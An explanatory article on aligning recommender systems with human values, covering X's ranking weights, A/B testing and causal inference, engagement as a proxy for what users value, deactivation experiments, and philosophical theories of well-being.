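# Aligning recommender systems with human values: causal inference, ethics and policy

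## What is a recommender system, and what would it mean to align one?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a query from that person. Recommender systems fill social network feeds, choose the next song or video on streaming services, arrange the front pages of news apps and shops, and pick which job openings a person hears about. A search engine, by contrast, requires a query, so people can't use one to look for a news event they haven't heard of. Its results also vary much less from one person to the next. Modern recommender systems descend from the collaborative filtering software of the 1990s, which predicted one person's tastes from those of many others. The need for them has grown with the amount of material online.

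### From a pool of posts to a feed

Companies document little of how their recommenders run. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that many systems share, drawing on public material and the team's experience at several large platforms. First, human and automated moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter picks out candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand from a pool that may contain billions. A more precise model then predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. The system combines the predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score. Many systems then adjust the list as a whole, for example to avoid showing ten posts in a row on one subject.

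Recommender systems mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour toward items, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Most predict only the immediate response to the next batch of items, not what the user will think of the service in six months.

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed example. In August 2026 the company published much of the code behind its For You feed, including the parameters that weigh different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026). It withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to X, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and posts that machine learning finds elsewhere, and one model predicts engagement with all of them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code on a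 personal blog, traces a single request through the system. In its account, the model makes about sixty predictions for each of a few thousand candidate posts, including whether the user will like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system uses the resulting scores to select 50 posts and shows 35, keeping 15 spares because a later check removes some.

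The score itself is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

with one term for every kind of response. Two invented posts show how much depends on the weights.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.65 |

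With equal weights, post A ranks first. With a reply weight of 10, post B ranks first by a wide margin, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips once the reply weight exceeds 1.25, where B's advantage in replies (4 percentage points) makes up for its disadvantage in likes (5 points). Post B could be a recipe that invites questions, but it could just as easily be an insult that invites retaliation, and the formula has no term to distinguish them unless somebody adds one.

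X's published weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, have the same ratio as those in the second case, so post B would lead there too, by 0.325 to 0.15. But X also gives a predicted report a weight of minus 234. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report post B, its score drops by 0.234, to 0.091, and post A ranks first again.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that these weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, and that past likes and reports are not part of the sum. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for rarity, because people report posts so seldom that a small weight would have no noticeable effect. So the weights don't directly show how much the company cares about each action. They still reflect a value judgement, because somebody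 decided which actions count, in which direction, and how far each may move a post. Engineers can use software to try many combinations of weights and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure, but somebody still has to choose the measure.

Adjustments after the sum involve the same kind of choice. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which spreads attention across more authors. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The code that Twitter released in 2023 had a more commercial multiplier. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), it could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow the account and quadruple it among those who did. Platforms change their weights often, and the Knight First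 Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

### How anyone knows what a change does

Suppose a platform wants to raise its reply weight from 1 to 10. Engineers usually try the new weight on stored data and then run an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new weight while everyone else keeps the old one. If the results look good, the company extends the change in steps, sometimes keeping a few users on the old ranking to continue the comparison. Teams also set guardrails, which are limits on how much a change may lower other measures, such as the quality or variety of what people see. Stray and colleagues report that when a change improves one measure and hurts another, people inside the company negotiate over what to do.

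The random split solves a problem that more data alone would not. The effect of the new weight on one user is the difference between that user's month under the new weight and the same month under the old one. Only one of those months happens. The other is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same people under a different ranking, and nobody can observe it. For a single person, then, it is often impossible to say what a feed has done. For groups there is a way round. Random assignment makes two large groups alike on average in age, mood, politics and everything else, so the group on the old ranking shows roughly what would have happened to the group on the new one. The difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect:

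average treatment effect = mean outcome if everyone had the new ranking − mean outcome if everyone had the old one

An average effect can hide differences between users. Researchers would find an average of zero if the change did nothing, but also if it helped half the users and hurt the other half equally.

Outcomes come on different scales (minutes, survey points, degrees of warmth toward a political party), so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. Stray and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and linked social media use with a fall of 5% to 8% of an SD in self-reported mental health. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Few individuals would notice the change, but across hundreds of millions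 of users it could push many people past the point where they need help.

That study compared people who used social media to different degrees, and it concerned social media as a whole, of which ranking is one part. Loneliness, for example, might both lead people to use an app more and lower their mood, so use and low mood would be correlated even if the app had no effect on mood. This is called confounding, where a common cause of exposure and outcome makes their correlation misleading about whether one causes the other. Causation may also run the other way, if people who are already depressed spend more time online.

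Random assignment removes confounding, but on a social network one person's treatment can still affect another person's outcome, which is called interference. For example, if people on the new ranking write angrier replies, people on the old ranking read them too. This makes the two groups more alike than they would be if they couldn't interact, so a test can understate what the change would do once everybody has it.

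A dispute at X shows why the comparison matters. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, content that draws people in by making them angry, because angry replies caused people to see more of it. The company had responded a month earlier by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase, and applies it only to original posts between accounts that follow each other. Bier said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, but the reporter who covered the exchange in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) had not noticed such a fall. One person's feed is weak evidence, and a fall from one month to the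 next would not be much better, because the news changes too. Comparing users who got the new weight with a random group who kept the old one over the same weeks would come close to settling the dispute.

### What alignment means for a feed

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. This is harder for recommender systems because designers and users often want different things, and other people have a stake too. Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life, and ask how recommenders can "enact the values of the individuals and societies that they serve". On this view, a recommender is aligned to the degree that its selection and ordering of items advance what matters to the people it affects. Because alignment depends on these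 effects, it can't be judged by reading the code, and a company that chooses its weights with the best intentions can still run a misaligned feed.

Users are the most obvious of those people. Creators depend on the ranking for their audience and compete directly for it, since each slot can go to only one post. Readers also pay most attention to the top of a list, so a slightly lower score can make a musician's or a newspaper's audience much smaller. X's code makes some allowance for this by occasionally moving a post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place. The platform also has its own interests, usually revenue or subscriptions, though a public broadcaster may not seek profit.

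People who never use a recommender can also have a stake in how it ranks items. It can send crowds to a place that was quiet before, and it may also contribute to violence. During the British riots of 2024, mobs attacked mosques and refugee shelters, endangering the people inside whether or not they used X. Amnesty International (2025) concluded from X's published code that the platform's design had played a central role in spreading the false stories behind the violence. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and we cannot tell from an analysis of design how much of the violence would have happened under another ranking.

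Values can also conflict when only one user is involved. Stray and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for dieting videos and whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. Showing the videos would respect that person's choices, but withholding them might protect their health. The platform can only notice this conflict by inferring an illness that the user never disclosed, which intrudes on their privacy.

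A platform has two kinds of evidence about what a user wants. Revealed preference is what the platform infers from behaviour. For example, someone who watches every video of a car crash to the end presumably wants more of them. Stated preference is what the person says when asked, in a survey or through a control such as a "not interested" button. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate earlier recommendations. Behavioural data is plentiful, but only a small fraction of users ever see a survey. Companies therefore train models to predict from a user's behaviour how that user would have answered, and they can add the prediction to the score alongside likes and replies. How far the two kinds of preference diverge, and which deserves more trust when they do, has long been disputed.

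### A list of values and what it left open

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* is an attempt to give people who argue about these questions a common vocabulary. Eight of its 22 authors gave a technology company as their affiliation (four of them Meta, the others Google, Spotify and Adobe), and the rest came from universities, the BBC and non-profit organisations, with backgrounds that include computer science, psychiatry and law. A first version circulated in July 2022, and the journal version followed in June 2024.

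The authors started with four sources: a survey of AI ethics documents, a large BBC study of users, a collection of well-being measures, and an ethical design process from the engineering body IEEE. They discussed the combined list at a workshop organised through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with roughly 100 member organisations. About 40 people responded to the invitation. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The authors had expected this imbalance and added material to offset it, including African philosophical traditions that emphasise relationships between people and the feminist ethic of care. After several rounds of merging and editing, the list had 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public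 discourse, safety, and societal values such as labour, tradition and environmental sustainability.

The paper could hardly have described how companies build values into a ranking without insiders, since so little of that is public, but the insiders' employers have an interest in what counts as practical. The list of 32 values reflects what experts, most of them American, thought worth including. Workshop participants hardly mentioned the societal values as relevant to online platforms, while a workshop in Lagos or Jakarta might have put them near the top. The authors don't claim that the list is complete or universal, and they don't rank the values. Their account of how a company changes its recommender starts after somebody has decided which value to favour.

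Stray and colleagues end with eight open problems, the first of which is how to make that decision with all the affected groups involved. They also call for better measurements of values, controls that people will use (most never attract more than a few percent of users), feedback that does not come from behaviour, and ways to optimise long-term outcomes. Causal inference is another open problem, because researchers cannot tell from large observational studies whether social media causes depression or depressed people use it more. The last two problems are how to improve cooperation between companies and outside researchers, and between engineers and lawmakers, who use different words for the same things.

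Several disciplines now work on these problems, each with different questions about the same feed. In the reply weight example, a researcher in causal inference asks how raising the weight from 1 to 10 changes people's mood, knowledge or opinion of their opponents, compared with leaving it at 1. A philosopher asks questions that the size of that effect can't settle: whether livelier arguments are worth making people's evenings worse, whose experience counts, and whether the company had the right to decide. Lawmakers and courts have to settle who may require a platform to measure the effect or change the weight, and how strong the proof must be before they do.

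## Does engagement measure what users value?

To tell whether a higher reply weight serves people, we need some way of recognising value. Platforms can't observe how much a person values a post, so they mostly use engagement as a proxy, much as a school uses exam marks as a proxy for mathematical ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures the concept it stands for. A maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading ability. Similarly, viewing time may partly measure how hard a video is to switch off.

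Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this idea to recommender systems, using standards of evidence from the leading American handbook on educational and psychological testing. Judging engagement by those standards means checking whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what people value, whether people click for the reasons engineers assume, and whether the different behaviours relate to one another as expected. It also means checking whether engagement agrees with other measures, such as surveys, and what happens to people when a platform acts on it. Validity is a matter of degree, so engagement might be good enough for choosing between two recipe videos but not between political posts.

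### Why platforms rely on engagement

Engagement data is plentiful and easy to collect because users produce it whenever they open an app. It also records choices that require users to give something up, such as ten minutes to watch a video. Ticking "very satisfied" on a survey requires no such sacrifice and may just be politeness. Distorting a ranking with fake engagement also takes a great many accounts that behave like real people.

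That last advantage has limits, because people who want to exploit a ranking can attract real engagement instead of faking it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Facebook. In 2019 the company found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy material that had already drawn high engagement.

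The best evidence for engagement as a measure of what users value comes from the same paper, which grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Several platforms have kept some users for months or years on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Those users spend much less time on the platform, and fewer of them keep coming back (lower retention). When Facebook and Instagram tried nearly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell over three months by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the companies' normal feeds use many other signals and the chronological versions usually keep some quality filters. Still, the higher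 use of ranked feeds suggests that they give people at least some of what they want.

Instagram has claimed that users grew less satisfied with chronological feeds. If true, this would support using people's own answers as well as their behaviour to rank posts. But the company has an interest in that conclusion, and overall satisfaction with a feed could rise even if it chose worse posts on some subjects.

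### When watching and endorsing disagree

In a hypothetical example with two types of video, viewers watch type X to the end 90% of the time, but only 30% endorse it, meaning they say they want more like it. Viewers watch type Y to the end 50% of the time, and 80% endorse it.

| | Watched to the end | Endorsed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Type Y | 50% | 80% | 65% |

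Ranking by completed views puts X first, while ranking by endorsement puts Y first. In at least 60 of every 100 showings of X, the viewer watches to the end but doesn't want more. Y produces the opposite error, since at least 30 of every 100 showings please a viewer who leaves early, perhaps because a repair video answered the question in its first minute. A platform that adds a survey to the score still has to choose the weights. Equal weights put Y ahead, but X takes the lead once completed views get more than about 56% of the weight.

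Real feeds seem to contain a lot of content that users engage with but don't value. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis, which found that users were less likely than average to call the posts with the highest reach "good for the world" and more likely to call them "bad for the world". Workshop participants thought the conflict between engagement and quality was sharpest for politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to get comments and shares.

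In the 2020 experiments, however, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranked feeds in that comparison also used quality signals, which may explain the difference better than engagement does. Studying only the posts that users saw can also mislead researchers, because a post can reach the top of a feed through either high predicted engagement or high quality. The two can therefore look negatively correlated among top-ranked posts even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

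### How more use can mean less value

Zuckerberg's observation is about single posts. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically modeled whole sessions. In their model, a platform that only wants to make its users happy can still make them worse off. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

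In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight to the next one with probability *p*, called the moreishness of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. The reflective self also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

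A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second, the user stays only because the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

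expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all of this and opens the app only if the expected value is not negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Session length (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that holds interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
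| More moreish content | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Moreish content at the limit | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these feeds double session length, but one also doubles the value to the user while the other reduces it to zero. An A/B test that recorded only session length would score them the same. If the content were any more moreish than in the last row, the user would stop opening the app, so an engineer who increased moreishness step by step would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

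Moreish content is often enjoyable too, so the paper also includes a case where *p* and *v* rise together. If *v* = 2 + *p* and the other numbers stay at their starting points, value rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at *p* = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. As *p* rises further, sessions keep growing to nearly 30 items while value falls to zero. Engagement is a good guide to value up to the peak and a bad one beyond it, and the platform can't tell from session length whether it has passed the peak.

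The model shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often. It also assumes that the preferences users hold on reflection are their real ones. Philosophers have reason to question this, since someone who regrets an evening of comedy clips might be wrong to regret it.

There is some experimental evidence that impulse contributes to engagement. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. Participants who could set limits on their own future screen time used social media substantially less. Temporary payments for cutting down had effects that persisted, which suggests that use is partly habit. The paper's economic model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The exact share depends on the model, but people's use of the limits is direct evidence that they wanted to use social media less than they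 otherwise would have. By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so it would be wrong to dismiss engagement as mere compulsion.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why feeds might come to favour impulsive reactions even if nobody intends it. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore rely on them. Lerman presents no new data to support this argument.

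### Whether people come back

In Kleinberg's model, the user returns only while visits are worthwhile on balance, so retention is better evidence of value than time spent in a session. Platforms also have a commercial reason to prefer retention. According to the essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023), companies treat engagement as a means to an end and would choose retention over engagement if they had to pick one.

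Engagement and what users value can move in opposite directions, and it can take a long time to find out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed many of the quality signals from some users' rankings, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the version that people used less in the long run.

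Retention is still a coarse measure. In Kleinberg's model, a user who returns has shown that the visits are worth something, but not how much. A feed that leaves people barely better off would retain them as well as one that greatly improves their lives, at least until a better alternative came along.

### Inferring value from a "see less often" click

Platforms record far more than session length, and some behaviours are better evidence of value than others. Milli and colleagues tried to work out how much better, using data on the notifications that Twitter sends to recommend posts. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification. They then chose an anchor variable, their term for a behaviour whose meaning they could be confident about. Theirs was pressing "see less often", which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

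A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 1.5% of the notifications they click, then three-quarters of the clicked notifications must be unvalued, since 1.5 is three-quarters of 2, and there is only a 25% chance that a user values a notification they click.

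But people often click to see what a notification is about, and only then ask to see fewer like it. If they press the button on 4% of the unvalued notifications they click, the same 1.5% press rate means that 37.5% of clicked notifications are unvalued, and the chance that a clicked notification is valued rises to 62.5%.

The researchers ran into this problem with the real data. An early version of their model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, and it gave a clicked notification a 32% chance of being valuable, lower than the 50% they had assumed before looking at any behaviour. Adding the link raised the estimate to 65%. The estimates were 77% for watching a video, 93% for replying, and higher still for retweeting.

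The method needs several assumptions about the anchor:

- Pressing the button must carry information about value, whatever else the user has done.
- It must come last, so that it doesn't influence the other recorded behaviours.
- A press must mean the same thing whether or not the user clicked first.

The researchers also had to estimate how people behave toward notifications they value and ones they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this a heuristic and warn that it needs care. If the algorithm had been built to win clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value, and the measure that was supposed to replace engagement would then partly reflect it.

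The anchor can also fail to reflect what users value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people used it to bookmark posts or to end a conversation. They tested their model's validity only by checking whether it ranked the behaviours in a plausible order. This is weak support, because they had revised the model after an earlier version produced an implausible order. Comparing the inferred values with survey answers would be a stronger test.

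### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal publication 2025) reports an audit that included a survey of Twitter users. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the platform's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. For each of these posts, in random order, participants said what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If the post was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to a political group, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

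The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. These are some of the differences they found between the ranked and chronological posts:

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
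| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Twitter users' behaviour showed a clear preference for the ranked feed, which made them spend more time on the platform in the company's own experiments. When asked, they preferred it only slightly, and they preferred the chronological selection for political posts. The ranked feed also produced more anger. Participants' choices of whom to follow can't explain this, because the chronological posts came from accounts they followed too. But participants also felt happier reading the ranked posts, contrary to what many critics of engagement would predict.

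The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts as 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction came from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. People who choose their own political posts may therefore end up with a calmer feed that mostly agrees with them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility toward opponents, they got much less hostility without the extra agreement, which suggests that the tilt toward the reader's own side is avoidable.

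The simulated feed had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so it had few chances to include a civil post from the other side. A platform choosing from millions might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they rated every post in turn, which people don't do when scrolling. The audit measured reactions to individual posts on one occasion, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

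### Paying people to stay away

Someone could want to see every post in a feed and still be worse off for having spent the evening there. To test whether using a platform leaves people worse off, researchers have paid them to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated it reported higher well-being and spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Afterwards, they used Facebook less and would accept less money to give it up.

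*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports small effects from a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Participants later reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review cited in the paper improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

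People in this experiment needed payment to do something that made them feel slightly better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that use reveals value, but there are other explanations. Mood is only part of what people care about, and someone might accept more anxiety in exchange for news of an election or of distant friends. Most of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, went to other apps on the phone, so the study mainly compares these platforms with their competitors. It also excludes people who valued the platform too much to leave it for $25 a week. In the earlier study, the prices people put on Facebook fell after the break, but Allcott and colleagues concluded that even the lower prices implied substantial benefits to users.

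Those prices have a weakness of their own. They show what a platform is worth to one person while everyone else stays on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about the other case, in which everybody leaves together. To encourage careful answers, the researchers told participants that they would later draw a random offer and carry it out if the earlier answers implied acceptance. The follow-up brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports these results for people who used the apps:

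| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone for four weeks | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if other participants are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the app's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |
| Users who say they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

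A student can, without contradiction, demand $55 to quit TikTok alone and offer to pay $24 for everyone to quit, because quitting alone means missing what everyone else is talking about. Among users who wanted the app gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. The researchers call this a product market trap. Even someone who never acts on impulse would stay, and the platform would record that person as engaged and loyal.

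An ordinary A/B test would miss the trap, because people in both groups still live among users of the app. The experiment studied whole platforms and students aged 18 or over, so it can't show whether a different ranking would weaken the trap or how strongly it affects older users. The averages also hide disagreement among users. Fewer than half of Instagram's users put a negative value on it, so a minority who gave it large negative values must have pulled the average below zero.

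### What surveys add, and what they miss

The last two rows of that table also give reason for caution about stated preferences. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay to have the app off their campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. On Instagram, more users preferred a world without the app than would pay to have it off their campus. The first question covers one campus for four weeks and the second covers the whole world permanently, and Bursztyn and colleagues report that individual answers to the two were highly correlated. Still, the two questions lead to different conclusions about whether most TikTok users are trapped.

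Surveys about single posts have the same problem. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often found that users answered differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. Users almost always choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales. The popular question of whether a post was worth the user's time is easy to satisfy, so it does little to separate good posts from excellent ones. Companies can also choose wording that suits their purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company adopted "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation, which made it easier to justify demoting misinformation.

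Surveys can be more representative than engagement data, because a platform can put a question to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users accounts for most clicks and comments. But not everyone in the sample will answer, and the models that fill in the missing answers can predict them poorly. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Five of the seven platforms were using such surveys in some form, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute has found that the use of surveys as recommendation signals is far from widespread.

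Even weak predictions can change a feed when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content and cut views of misinformation by 12%. Another Facebook model predicted which posts users would dismiss with the X in the corner. Using it in the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But changes to ranking typically shift broader outcomes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such null results don't prove that platforms have no effect, partly because experiments on individual viewers miss how publishers adapt to a ranking.

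User controls are a limited guide to what people want, because few people use them and the default setting has a large influence on the result. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. We can't take either figure as the share of people who prefer not to see likes.

Some people's considered preferences may also concern more than their own enjoyment. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked each participant to build a feed for an invented person. Participants chose sources that were more reliable than those in an engagement-maximising feed and found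 the result more satisfying, but they still included entertainment and subjects the person would like. The study can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and engagement is, because it excluded people without one. Choosing for somebody else may also reveal what people think a feed ought to contain more than what they would enjoy reading themselves.

The criterion companies use to choose survey questions matters as much as the wording. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared three questions about recommended videos, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. One asked how likely users were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth the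 user's time, or whether it matched their interests, did not significantly improve the model. In a 14-day live test that used predicted answers to the question about returning to rank posts, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, and users reported fewer posts and pressed "not interested" less often.

The drop in complaints suggests that the new ranking removed some posts people disliked. But the survey question asks people to forecast their own behaviour, so a student caught in the TikTok trap could truthfully answer "very likely". If a company keeps only the questions that predict return visits, it will discard "worth your time", even if that question better reflects what users value.

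## What should a recommender promote?

A company that ranks posts by predicted return visits will build a different feed from one that ranks them by how likely users are to say the posts were worth their time. More data can't show whether either company chose the right target, because that depends on what a feed ought to do for people. Ethical theories differ on this, and a platform would have to measure something different under each one.

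For a single user, the relevant theories are about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort them into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only suffering is bad. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the degree that they get what they want. Some count actual desires, and others count only informed desires, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Objective list theorists hold that things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

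All of these theories face well-known objections. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give anyone a lifetime of pleasant experiences while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The actual-desire theory seems to imply that an addict benefits from every dose. Whoever writes an objective list may be wrong about what is good for other people.

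### One viewer, four verdicts

Suppose a woman watches dieting videos every evening. She finishes most of them, has liked several and has never pressed "not interested". A platform that ranks by engagement will show her more. Whether it should depends on facts missing from that record, which fits at least three stories:

- **Diabetes.** Her doctor has told her to lose weight. She wants the recipes, but the videos bore her and leave her slightly gloomy.
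- **False belief.** She enjoys the videos and wants more of them, but only because she wrongly thinks the fasting method they teach is safe.
- **Eating disorder.** She is dangerously underweight. The videos soothe her, and she wants to keep losing weight although she understands the risks.

If we consider only her present mood, wishes and health, the theories give these verdicts on whether to show her more dieting videos or fewer:

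| What counts | Diabetes | False belief | Eating disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Fewer | More | More |
| Actual desires | More | More | More |
| Informed desires | More | Fewer | More |
| Objective list | More | Fewer | Fewer |

No two rows are the same, although the viewing record is.

Hedonists count pleasure over a whole life, so the first row could change if the illness later made her miserable. A platform that took hedonism seriously would have to ask about her mood at random times of day, including when the app is closed. Suppose her mood rises by 2 points on a ten-point scale during half an hour of videos, but for the next four hours it is half a point lower than if she hadn't watched. She gains 1 point-hour and loses 2, so the session leaves her worse off. A survey straight after the last video would record only the gain. The questions about happiness, depression and anxiety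 in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiment come close to a hedonist's measure, though the experiment studied whole platforms rather than one type of video.

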